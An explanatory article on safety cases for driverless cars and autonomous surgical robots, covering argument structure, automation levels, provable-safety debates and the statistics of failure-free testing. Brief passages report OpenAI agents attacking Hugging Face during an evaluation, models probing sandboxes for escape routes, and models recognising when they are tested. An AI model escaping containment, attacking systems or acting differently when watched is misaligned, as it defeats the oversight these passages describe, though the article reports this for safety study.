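# What safety cases can and cannot yet show for driverless cars and autonomous surgical robots

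## What is a safety case?

A safety case is a reasoned argument, usually in writing, for believing that a machine or plant is safe enough to use for a stated purpose and in stated surroundings, together with the evidence behind it. Nuclear operators, oil companies, railways and the aviation industry have relied on safety cases for decades, usually before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as starting up a plant. The developer normally writes the case, an independent reviewer checks it, and then a board or regulator decides. Developers of driverless cars have adopted the method, and robots that perform parts of an operation by themselves need safety cases too. Both machines do a narrow job and depend on learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Learned components make the argument much harder to complete.

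### Claims, argument and evidence

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. Claims are statements about a property of the system or of one of its parts. Evidence is factual material such as test results, measurements, analyses and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and people are most tempted to leave this part out. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, insist that a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practice is not a safety case, because someone must also explain why the information is enough. The top claim must concern an outcome (the system is safe enough) and not a process (the team used the best available tests), and the author must state the conditions under which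 the argument holds.

"The system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support or refute, so the author breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one at the bottom. Bloomfield and colleagues allow only a few kinds of step: give a claim a more precise meaning, split it into parts, replace it with a claim about something equivalent, calculate or prove a value, or attach evidence directly. Each step needs its own justification, which they call a side claim. If the author splits a claim into four parts, for instance, the side claim is that the four together amount to the original. A claim that the author asserts without support is an assumption.

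Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, writing for KAN, the German commission on occupational safety standards, give a household example. A product is safe if its electrical hazard is under control. (A hazard is a condition of the system and its surroundings that could lead to harm.) The hazard is under control if the power cable is undamaged, and the cable stays undamaged if the insulation is adequate. This argument may hold only for an experienced user and for currents below a certain level. Once those assumptions are written down, engineers can monitor them while the product is in service.

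### A pedestrian at a crossing

Take the claim that a car will not hit a pedestrian at a crossing. As it stands, the claim is false of every car ever built: a child can run out from behind a parked van two metres from the bumper, and no brake will help. So the first step is to make it precise. On city streets with a limit of 50 km/h, in daylight and on dry roads, the car, while driving itself, hits people on marked crossings no more often than some stated rate. (What rate to demand is a hard question of its own.)

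Some arithmetic then ties the parts together. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second. Suppose that it takes half a second to react, which uses up 7 metres, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which uses up another 14. It needs 21 metres to stop, and the claim splits along these lines:

| Subclaim | Evidence it needs | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a person on the crossing, or stepping onto it, from at least 21 metres away | Detection rates on recorded and staged scenes that played no part in training | The scenes include no wheelchair users and no low sun |
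| Once it has detected the person, it starts braking within half a second | Timing measurements; analysis or proof of the braking rule | The software mistakes someone stepping out for someone waiting |
| The brakes deliver 7 metres per second squared | Track tests with a full load and worn tyres | The test track has better asphalt than the city |
| If a sensor or computer fails, the car notices and stops safely | Tests in which engineers cause faults on purpose | Nobody thought of the fault that occurs |
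| The car does not drive itself in rain or darkness | Tests of how it recognises both | The road is still wet an hour after the rain |

The numbers are illustrative, but the rows do depend on each other. On a wet road where the brakes manage 4 metres per second squared, the same car needs about 31 metres to stop. That makes both the brake figure and the distance in the detection claim wrong, even though the camera and its software have not changed. Even together, the five subclaims do not establish the claim above them, because none covers the person who appears from behind the van at 10 metres. The author could add a sixth, that the car slows down wherever something blocks its view of the kerb, but would need evidence for that too.

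Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a specific reason to doubt a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to stop trusting its support. A video of the car driving past a pedestrian without detecting her is a rebutting defeater. If engineers discover that every pedestrian in the test scenes was an adult, that is an undercutting defeater. The car may still detect children, but the tests are no longer evidence that it does. Real cases go much deeper than five rows. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows this for the learned part of a single emergency-braking function.

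### Being safe and being shown to be safe

Whether a car is safe depends on the car and the roads, not on what people know about it. A driverless car might therefore be safer than any human driver even if its maker has no way to demonstrate it, and a machine can run for years without a disaster while being dangerous all along. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, described an accident waiting to happen, in which seven factors had built up over three decades before they combined fatally.

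A safety case deals with this gap by assuming, as Buhl and colleagues put it, that the system is unsafe unless somebody argues convincingly that it is not. This demanding rule will sometimes keep a safe machine out of use. The work of meeting it is called assurance, which means justifying confidence that a system will not fail in stated ways more often than a stated rate. Assurance does not itself change the machine, though the engineers who do it may well find hazards and fix them.

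A safety case can also fail in the opposite way, by persuading readers that a dangerous machine is safe. Critics cited by Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write and no easier to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that such evidence is hard to produce. They add that practitioners mostly consider the method effective. This is weak evidence, because practitioners write the safety cases themselves.

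### Where the method came from

For most of the twentieth century, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport assured safety by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach by showing that a company could follow every rule without examining the safety of its plant as a whole. The nuclear industry was early to work on assuring computer-based systems, and Bloomfield and Bishop's *Safety and Assurance Cases* traces its influence on that work back to the late 1970s.

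The best-known turning point for safety cases was the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform on 6 July 1988. The first of the Cullen Inquiry's 106 recommendations was that every operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). British regulations made this law in 1992, and an operator who ignored the procedures in its own safety case could be prosecuted. Similar rules for the railways came in 1994. The United States kept a prescriptive regime offshore, and Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* describes the calls after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster to replace it with something closer to the British model.

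People can write a good prescriptive standard only after many others have built the technology and watched it fail. Nobody has that experience with a new technology yet, which is why Adler and Kläs recommend safety arguments in such cases. For the same reason, newer standards for autonomous machines, such as UL 4600, set objectives and leave the developer to argue that the machine meets them. These arguments are harder to assess than compliance with a rule. An inspector can check a guard rail against a rule in a minute, but an argument written for one particular machine takes an expert to judge, and the expert can be wrong.

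The older industries also had the advantage of precise specifications, stable designs and known ways of failing. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that classical safety cases rest on these, while nobody engineers an AI system line by line to a full description of its behaviour. They are writing mainly about generative AI. A driverless car combines classically engineered parts, such as its brakes, with AI software that detects pedestrians.

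### The loop inside both machines

Underneath, a driverless car and an autonomous surgical robot work in the same way. They run through a loop, many times a second, that roboticists abbreviate to "sense, think, act":

1. Sensors take readings. A car has cameras, radar and often laser rangefinders; a surgical robot may have an endoscope, force sensors and scans from before the operation.
2. Perception turns the readings into a description: a cyclist here, the edge of a tumour there.
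3. The machine keeps a model of its surroundings, with positions, movements and a guess at what comes next.
4. A decision follows, such as to brake or to place the next stitch.
5. Motors and actuators carry it out, the surroundings change, and the loop starts again.

Developers use learned components mainly for perception. Nobody has been able to specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like from every angle and in any clothing, so developers train a neural network on labelled examples. This works well but leaves no specification to check the network against. Learned software can also predict what other people on the road will do, or choose the car's next action. The last step, carrying out that action, usually relies on conventional control engineering.

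The order of the steps matters to a safety case because the decision software has no access to the street except through the model. If perception misses a pedestrian, a car with a flawless braking rule will still drive straight over the crossing. A proof about the rule is therefore only as useful to the safety case as the evidence about perception. Surgery has the same weakness. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) warn in *Medical robotics* that the risk of a malfunction harming the patient grows as robots take over more of the control loop and humans oversee less of it.

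### The operational design domain

A developer only has to argue that a system is safe within its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. For a car, these are roads, weather, speeds and times of day. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual reference for such terms, gives the example of a vehicle that works only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. For a surgical robot, the equivalent would be a list of procedures and the patients suitable for them.

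Narrowing the domain is the easiest way to strengthen a safety case. If the developer excludes rain, the wet-road problem at the crossing goes away, but only if the car detects rain and responds to it. The developer has therefore replaced a claim about braking with a claim about recognising conditions, which also needs evidence. The boundary of the domain can also be unclear. SAE International describes a motorway feature that requires visible lane lines. It can continue over a short stretch of faded paint by following the car in front or a digital map, but over a longer stretch it has to hand control back to a human, and the system itself determines whether the stretch is short enough to continue.

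### Who has to notice a failure

A system's level of automation determines who is supposed to notice when something goes wrong. SAE International defines six levels for driving. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines six for surgery, according to whether the surgeon or the robot generates a plan, selects it, executes it and monitors it.

| Level | Driving: what the system does | Who must notice a failure | Surgery: what the robot does | Who must notice a failure |
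|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; at most warnings or emergency braking | Driver | There is no robot | Surgeon |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, not both | Driver | Steadies, guides or limits movements that the surgeon controls throughout | Surgeon, with some help from the robot |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver, who watches the road all the time | Carries out a preprogrammed task that the surgeon selects | Robot monitors the task; surgeon watches and steps in |
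| 3 | Does all the driving within its domain, but needs a human to take over | System, which alerts the human; the human must also notice obvious faults such as a burst tyre | Proposes plans for this patient and carries out the one the surgeon approves | Robot monitors its work; surgeon watches and steps in |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain and handles its own failures | System | Picks the best plan, gets approval, and can finish unaided | Robot, under a surgeon's supervision |
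| 5 | The same, wherever a human could drive | System | Plans and performs the whole operation without approval | Robot |

In a car, responsibility for watching the road passes to the system at level 3, though the person in the driving seat must still respond to an alert. From level 4 up, the safety case can no longer rely on that person. Surgery has no equivalent handover, because a surgeon may supervise at any level on Lee and colleagues' scale. At the middle levels, the surgeon and the robot both monitor the operation, and each might rely on the other to do it.

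Surgical scales number their levels differently. A robot that merely copies the surgeon's hand movements is at level 0 on the original scale, proposed by Yang and colleagues, but at level 1 for Lee and colleagues. A level also describes only the division of roles that the manufacturer has designed, not how well the machine performs its part, so the claim that a car is "level 4" still needs a safety case.

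### The minimal risk condition

A system that has to handle its own failures needs a stable state it can enter when it cannot continue, called the minimal risk condition. For cars, SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on what has failed, SAE allows anything from stopping in the current lane to driving back to the depot.

This breadth causes problems. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer. The car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in a lane with traffic coming up behind. That may be the best this car can do, but the road and the rest of the vehicle are fine, and a car with enough spare sensors would have reached the shoulder. The post therefore argues for two terms, one for the state that the damaged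 system can reach and one for the state that people should expect given the road and the vehicle's mechanical condition. The two states are the same when a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, but they differ after the collision with the deer, where the driving system has failed even though it failed gracefully.

A safety case's claim that the car always reaches a minimal risk condition can be tested only if that condition is fixed, such as a stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or the vehicle's mechanics prevent it. If the condition is whatever the car manages under the circumstances, the claim is true by definition and needs no evidence.

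A driverless car can stop on the hard shoulder, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through closing a blood vessel leaves the patient in an unstable state. In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) envisage catheter robots that pause when they detect a fault, supervised by a remote specialist, with local staff who have learned when and how to intervene. In that design, the safe state includes a trained person at the bedside, so a safety case would need evidence about that person as well as the robot.

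## Why treat narrow systems as a test of whether safety can be demonstrated?

A driverless car that can pull over, or a surgical robot with a surgeon standing beside it, is an easy case by the standards of AI. Each has one job, and people can usually see when it goes wrong. If the methods of assurance fail on easy cases, they probably won't work on hard ones. For the car, the argument goes like this:

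1. To demonstrate that a system is safe, people need to know what it can do, state what it should do, recognise harm when it happens, and collect enough trials to estimate how often it happens.
2. A driverless car does well on all four counts. It can steer, brake and accelerate. Its task is to reach an address without hitting anything. A collision is hard to miss, and a fleet repeats the task thousands of times a day.
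3. Systems with wider perception, more actions and less settled goals are no better placed on any count, and worse on most.
4. So if nobody can demonstrate that a car is safe, nobody is likely to demonstrate it for broader systems with the same methods.

David Manheim (2024) takes a related, optimistic view in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. He thinks engineers could give cars provable guarantees, and that stronger guarantees for general AI depend on the same kind of progress that driving needs.

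### Three kinds of narrowness

"Narrow" can mean that a system has few actions, limited inputs or a closed environment, and these do not always go together.

Having few possible actions helps because engineers can calculate what each one leads to, as with the braking distances at the crossing. Limited inputs help because engineers can test them all. If a piece of software takes in five numbers, each with a hundred possible values, there are ten billion combinations, and a computer can try every one. A picture of a million pixels, each either black or white, has 2^1,000,000 possible versions, a number about 301,000 digits long and far too many to test. A closed environment, such as the fenced space around a factory robot, helps because it contains only things that the designers have listed, whereas something new can turn up in an open environment on any day.

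| System | Actions | Inputs | Environment | Harm from one failure | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance network for aircraft | A few turning instructions | A handful of numbers, such as distance and speed | Nearly closed: aircraft in the sky | A mid-air collision | Unlimited in simulation, rare in flight |
| Driverless car | Steer, brake, accelerate | Camera, radar and laser data | Open: the street | Usually a few people at most | Plentiful on real roads |
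| Surgical robot | Move, cut and stitch with a few instruments | Endoscope images, forces, scans | A controlled room, but each patient's anatomy differs | One patient, sometimes with a delay | Few, and the final ones need patients |
| General-purpose model | Any text or code; with tools, any command that the tools allow | Anything that a user or program sends | Open: wherever someone connects it | From a wrong answer to a catastrophe | Cheap, but they may not resemble real use |

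Driving is narrow only in the first of these senses. The software chooses only a steering angle and a change of speed, but it has to base those choices on images of a street that anyone may walk into. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who commented on Manheim's post, lists dogs, toddlers, deer and kangaroos among the things whose movements a car must predict. He adds that companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport, whose riders move in new ways. A developer can exclude rain from the operational design domain, but a car that drives in a city will still have to handle toddlers.

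This makes the fourth step of the argument more plausible. The hard part of driving is learned perception in an open environment, and broader systems also have to cope with open environments. If assurance fails there for cars, the cause will be a difficulty that broader systems share. But a safety case that succeeds because a car can take so few actions would be of little use for a model that can write and run any program.

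### If the demonstration fails, and if it succeeds

An unsuccessful attempt to demonstrate that driverless cars are safe would be evidence of danger only if it turned up actual failures, such as pedestrians the car did not detect. The attempt might instead fall short because there were too few test miles, or because the target was so strict that no practical amount of evidence could meet it.

The third step is also too strong. A car at the crossing has half a second to react. A language model that drafts a contract can wait while a lawyer reads the draft, and it can decline a request without stranding anyone in a traffic lane. For such uses, a safety case could rest largely on human review and need much less evidence about the model. This advantage disappears once the model acts by itself, faster than anyone can review its actions.

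Success with cars would be encouraging, but it might depend on features that broader systems lack. One is a task defined well enough for engineers to measure the hazard. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example, a learned system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm the patient. The developers defined "sudden" as a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. Clinicians had made such changes in 3 per cent of the test cases, while the system recommended them in 35 per cent. The developers then added a penalty for large changes, adjusted the inputs and retrained the system, and its rate fell to 8 per cent.

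Nobody can set such a threshold for a model before knowing what job it will do. Engineers traditionally look for hazards by asking what would happen if each output of a design were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that for AI they may also have to ask what happens if an output is a lie, biased or offensive. Dishonesty, bias and offensiveness are much harder to measure than a dose.

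Cars also do a limited amount of harm at a time. A bad crash may kill several people, but the operator can then take the fleet off the road and look for the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby list this kind of recovery as a standard strategy for dependable systems, but warn that it does not directly apply where the harm would be irreversible or existential. They suggest that existential risks might demand failure rates of around 10^-12, compared with 10^-9 for fatal accidents in cars and aircraft, though they call these figures speculative. On those figures, the evidence would have to support a failure rate a thousand times lower than the one required for a car.

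Plentiful trials may also be weaker evidence for language models than for cars, although they cost much less to run. A trial is useful evidence only if the system behaves in it as it would in use. Engineers seldom have to worry that a car drives better because it has recognised the test track, but the equivalent is a real concern with language models. The AI company OpenAI now advises developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026).

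### The dispute over provably safe cars

Manheim wrote his post for critics who think that mathematical proof is useless once a system has to deal with the physical world. He did not claim that proof would make AI safe in general, only that it could work for a car. His proposal has three parts:

- The car's software runs on a small operating-system kernel, and engineers have proved that the kernel is free of certain faults, such as deadlocks.
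- Engineers estimate how often the sensors miss a car or a person, as they already do for other hardware, and build in redundancy.
- The car follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. A proof shows that a car obeying them does not cause accidents, provided that its sensors are right and other people behave reasonably.

A neural network that nobody can verify would still drive the car, so Manheim suggests putting simple, proven code between the network and the controls to block any command that breaks the rules.

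Dietterich's objection applies mainly to the second part. Safety engineers know how to work with failure rates for brakes and engines. Perception is harder because the car must also detect when it is uncertain about what it perceives, so that it can drive more cautiously. Dietterich considers this solved for uncertainty within the range of the training data. But the car can recognise a new kind of object as new only if the network's internal representation separates it from familiar things, and he believes nobody can guarantee this. For example, a network might represent a person on an unfamiliar type of scooter the same way as a parked bicycle, and the car would then treat the rider as a parked bicycle with full confidence. He concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved.

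Manheim agreed with Dietterich's point as a general claim but denied that it affected the narrower task of designing cars that do not cause accidents. His denial is not convincing, because his guarantee depends on a failure rate for the sensors and the software that interprets them, and Dietterich argued that nobody can guarantee such a rate for things the car has never encountered.

Another critic attacked the third part. The post originally claimed that cars obeying the rules would *have* accidents only if their sensors were incorrect. The critic brought up slippery roads and pedestrians who follow no rules. He was wrong to say that the rules leave pedestrians out. The rules require a car to be able to brake before it comes within 50 centimetres of a pedestrian, but they also assume that pedestrians behave within reasonable limits. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions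 for pedestrians who jump out where there is no crossing, for other illegal acts, and for meteors and lightning.

Changing that one word turned a claim about how often people get hurt into a claim about whose fault it is. A car could obey every rule and hit a child who ran out in a way the rules class as unreasonable, and it would not count as the cause. Manheim replies, fairly, that no driver can avoid every such collision, and that a system able to prevent all harm would need control over everybody else on the road. But a city deciding whether to admit the cars still needs to know how many children they will hit, which the proof does not show.

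Dietterich suggested a more honest name, "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning that the proof holds if a stated list of assumptions is true. He proposed measuring progress by how much engineers can shorten the list. Manheim liked the idea and put the phrase in his title. This is a weaker claim than provable safety, but it gives proof a sensible place in a safety case, where each assumption becomes a claim that needs its own evidence. Some of that evidence must be renewed for as long as the car is in service. Dietterich warned that complex systems tend to drift towards greater risk, often because the organisation that maintains them cuts its budget or loses staff.

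Manheim's car is a modest application of a research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI. Its supporters want a formal model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in that model, and a proof that the AI system meets the specification. For a car, traffic law supplies part of the specification. The risks of highly autonomous AI have no such starting point, and Manheim accepts that people would have to define safety before a proof of it could mean anything. In the 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals speculative. They say engineers need to understand thoroughly how a system works inside to argue that it contains almost no faults, which is currently infeasible for learned components. This also applies to the network in a car. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather trust learned components as little as possible and have simpler systems check them, though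 they admit that on the road the checker may itself need learned perception.

### Safety cases for general-purpose models

Researchers and developers are already extending safety cases to general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, propose a single structure for narrow and general systems, which they call the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded). The top level is an ethical argument about who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. The next level is a safety argument for the whole system in its setting, and the level below that is an argument about the AI model. If the model has one purpose, the developer argues that it meets requirements derived from the system's hazards. If it is general-purpose, the developer argues that each dangerous capability is absent or under control.

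Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the general-purpose version has a weakness, because safety depends on context and developers of general-purpose models rarely specify one. They recommend that developers first make sure a model lacks behaviours that would be alarming in any context, such as undermining human oversight, and then assess its safety once someone has chosen a use for it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is more critical of existing work. Buhl and colleagues, among others, justify safety cases for AI partly by their long use in older industries. Feakins and colleagues answer that this history is relevant only if AI safety cases keep the techniques those industries developed. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are one check among many. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model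 and argue that it is fit for release because the developer found nothing wrong with it.

OpenAI has since turned to training, an earlier stage. In July 2026 its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In such a run, a highly capable model learns by trial and reward. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a second team member would write a dissent report looking for holes in the argument, and that each senior reviewer could veto the run. This amounts to an organised search for defeaters, although the reviewers would work for the developer.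 The guidelines don't cover deployment, the stage that Feakins and colleagues think others focus on too much.

During training, OpenAI keeps its models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments without access to the live internet. Sandboxes are an attempt to give systems with a great many possible actions a closed environment, which a car on a public street cannot have. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxes alone are not enough for highly capable models. A car on a fenced test track is easier to contain because it does not look for gaps in the fence. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, but if they fail, that is only weak evidence that the sandboxes would contain the next, more capable model.

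## How much testing would show that failures are rare enough?

The most direct evidence that a machine rarely fails is a long record of use without failures. A lower target failure rate requires a longer record, and the targets in aviation, driving and surgery differ widely.

### The targets

Aircraft have the strictest target. Catastrophic failures, which would prevent a safe landing, must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined working life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10^8 to 10^9 flights averaging 90 minutes, so the target is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

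For cars, the usual benchmark is the human driver. About 1.10 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death per three million hours, a rate roughly 300 times aviation's limit.

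The obvious benchmark for a surgical robot is the complication rate of human surgeons. Gallbladder removal is a common operation, and one of its worst complications is injury to the bile duct, which runs close to where the surgeon cuts. An illustrative rate for this injury is 0.3 per cent, or three patients in every thousand.

People disagree about whether matching humans is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that about 3,200 people die on German roads each year and that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. They therefore find it plausible that driverless cars should have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. But *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, by the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, cites a RAND estimate that, over 30 years, introducing cars soon that prevent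 10 per cent of deaths would save more lives than waiting for cars that prevent 90 per cent.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a car causes a death with probability p on each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without causing one is (1 − p)^n, which for a small p is very nearly e^(−pn). If p were high, a long run without deaths would be a remarkable piece of luck. Engineers decide how much luck they are willing to believe in. At 95 per cent confidence, they rule out every value of p that would give such a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. For a general confidence C, they set e^(−pn) equal to 1 − C and solve for p:

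p = −ln(1 − C) / n

The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate still consistent, at the chosen confidence, with a test with no failures. At 95 per cent confidence, it is −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, where n is the amount of testing.

| Failure | Target rate | Failure-free trials needed at 95% | If the target is ten times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 30 billion hours |
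| Death caused by a car | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 2.75 billion miles |
| Bile duct injury | 0.3% of operations (illustrative) | 1,000 operations | 10,000 operations |

A car exactly as safe as the average human would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it has only a 5 per cent chance of causing none and passing this test. A car 20 per cent safer than a human has a 9 per cent chance of passing, and a car ten times safer has a 74 per cent chance. To be reasonably sure of passing, the car has to be much better than the target. If the regulator instead demands "ten times better than a human", the test becomes ten times as long, and a car that is exactly ten times better has only a 5 per cent chance of passing.

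If one death occurs during testing, the developer can allow for it in the formula, which raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The 95 per cent confidence level describes how often the test would catch a car that was only just too dangerous, not the probability that the car is safe. Estimating that probability also requires a judgement about how safe this particular car was likely to be before the test.

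### Kalra and Paddock's miles

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated how much driving would be needed to support each of three claims. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
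|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures in the test, 95% confidence) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The car is 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

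The middle row needs so many miles because the developer has to see failures to measure their rate. The random scatter in a count of x deaths is about √x, so estimating the rate to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes (1.96/0.2)² deaths, which is 96. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Nobody would let a test fleet cause that many deaths to get a precise estimate.

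For the bottom row, Kalra and Paddock required an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect, and showing that a car is 5 per cent better than human drivers would take 215 billion. By the same formulas, the gallbladder example would take about 32,000 operations to measure the injury rate to within 20 per cent, and about 41,000 to show that a robot is 20 per cent better than surgeons. Trials of autonomous surgical robots have been far smaller.

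Showing that injuries and crashes are rare enough seems to take far fewer miles than showing it for deaths, and a large commercial fleet can drive that many. But a driverless car that has fewer minor crashes than human drivers do could still have more of the rare, severe ones, so a good injury record is only indirect evidence about deaths.

Kalra and Paddock also treated the human death rate as known, a simplification that favours the developer. The national rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and NHTSA's figures show it rising to 1.38 in 2021 before falling again. In 2025, state rates ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. Estimates of the national rate also differ. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA estimated 1.02 (reported by Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*), while the National Safety Council,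 a non-profit, estimated 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. A developer who wants to show a 5 per cent improvement on human drivers therefore lacks a benchmark accurate to 5 per cent.

### The results of 1993

Reliability engineers already knew this. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Strigini showed how little a failure-free record proves about software that has to be extremely reliable. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50–50. If every failure rate is treated as equally plausible beforehand, the chance of m more hours without failure is n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n and one in eleven when m is ten times n.

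An aircraft maker that relied on testing alone would need a billion hours of failure-free testing to expect a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours in service. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this to about 115,000 years of testing, or well over a century with 1,000 copies of the system running at once.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion about life-critical software in the same year. They also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program so that the working versions can outvote a faulty one. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours will very rarely fail together if their failures are independent, but testing cannot establish independence at such low rates either. Strigini applies similar reasoning to cars with several kinds of sensor. The extra sensors clearly help, but nobody knows how often the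 situations that make one fail will also make another fail.

### What has to be true of the trials

The bound of 3/n holds only if the trials are a random sample from the operational profile, meaning the situations the system meets in use and how often each occurs. A car might miss one pedestrian in 100,000 in ordinary light and one in 1,000 in low sun. If 1 per cent of its encounters with pedestrians happen in low sun, it misses about 2 in 100,000 overall. In a northern winter that share might be 10 per cent, and the car would miss about 11 in 100,000. Testing only in summer would not reveal this increase, however many miles the car drove.

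If a hospital uses a surgical robot only on patients with straightforward anatomy, the robot's complication rate can be compared only with surgeons' rate on similar patients.

Analysts also have to judge correctly whether each trial was a failure. Deaths are easy to count, but most evidence about cars concerns less serious events. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks the car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. If it wrongly allows a movement, the sensor records later reveal the mistake. If it intervenes and the car brakes safely, nobody can observe whether the braking was necessary, because it changed what happened next. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on their model. The same problem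 arises when a human safety driver takes the wheel during a test.

Logs may also record that the monitor failed, but not whether it braked unnecessarily or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad found that people who try to be cautious with such coarse data can still make dangerously optimistic claims.

Finally, the trials must be independent. A thousand successful trips down one empty street may be no more evidence than a single trip. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds, surprisingly, that in an analysis of driverless cars, confidence can keep growing towards certainty when the record includes some failures. This is probably because an unbroken run of successes might mean only that the trials were nearly identical, whereas an occasional failure is evidence that they were not.

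### What a software update does to the count

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers of driverless cars keep updating their software. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death and then receives an update. The new version has driven no miles, so there is no bound on its death rate. After it drives 10 million miles without a death, the bound is 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate.

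Strigini thinks it would be crazy to treat all the earlier driving as worthless when the update was meant to make the car safer. But it is hard to work out how much that driving should count. The old miles can support the new version only if the update did not make the car worse, and that claim needs its own evidence. A developer could avoid the problem by freezing the software, but would then leave known faults unfixed in cars on the road.

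The same question arises when a car's surroundings change, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example. The developer starts with 80 per cent confidence in the car and 90 per cent confidence that the new conditions are no harder than the old. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, confidence in the car is at least 84.4 per cent. A further 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raise this only to about 89.9 per cent. Adding more of them hardly helps, because the starting assumptions limit how high confidence can go.

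### Adding trials by simulation

By 2020 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). If simulated miles were as good evidence of safety as real ones, Waymo could already have measured its death rate to within 20 per cent.

Simulation can also concentrate on rare events. Suppose someone runs out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles. A simulator can stage a million such events, which would take about 100 billion miles of ordinary driving to encounter. If the car hits the person in 20 of them, the developer multiplies the collision rate per event (20 in a million) by the frequency of the event (one per 100,000 miles) and gets 0.02 collisions per 100 million miles.

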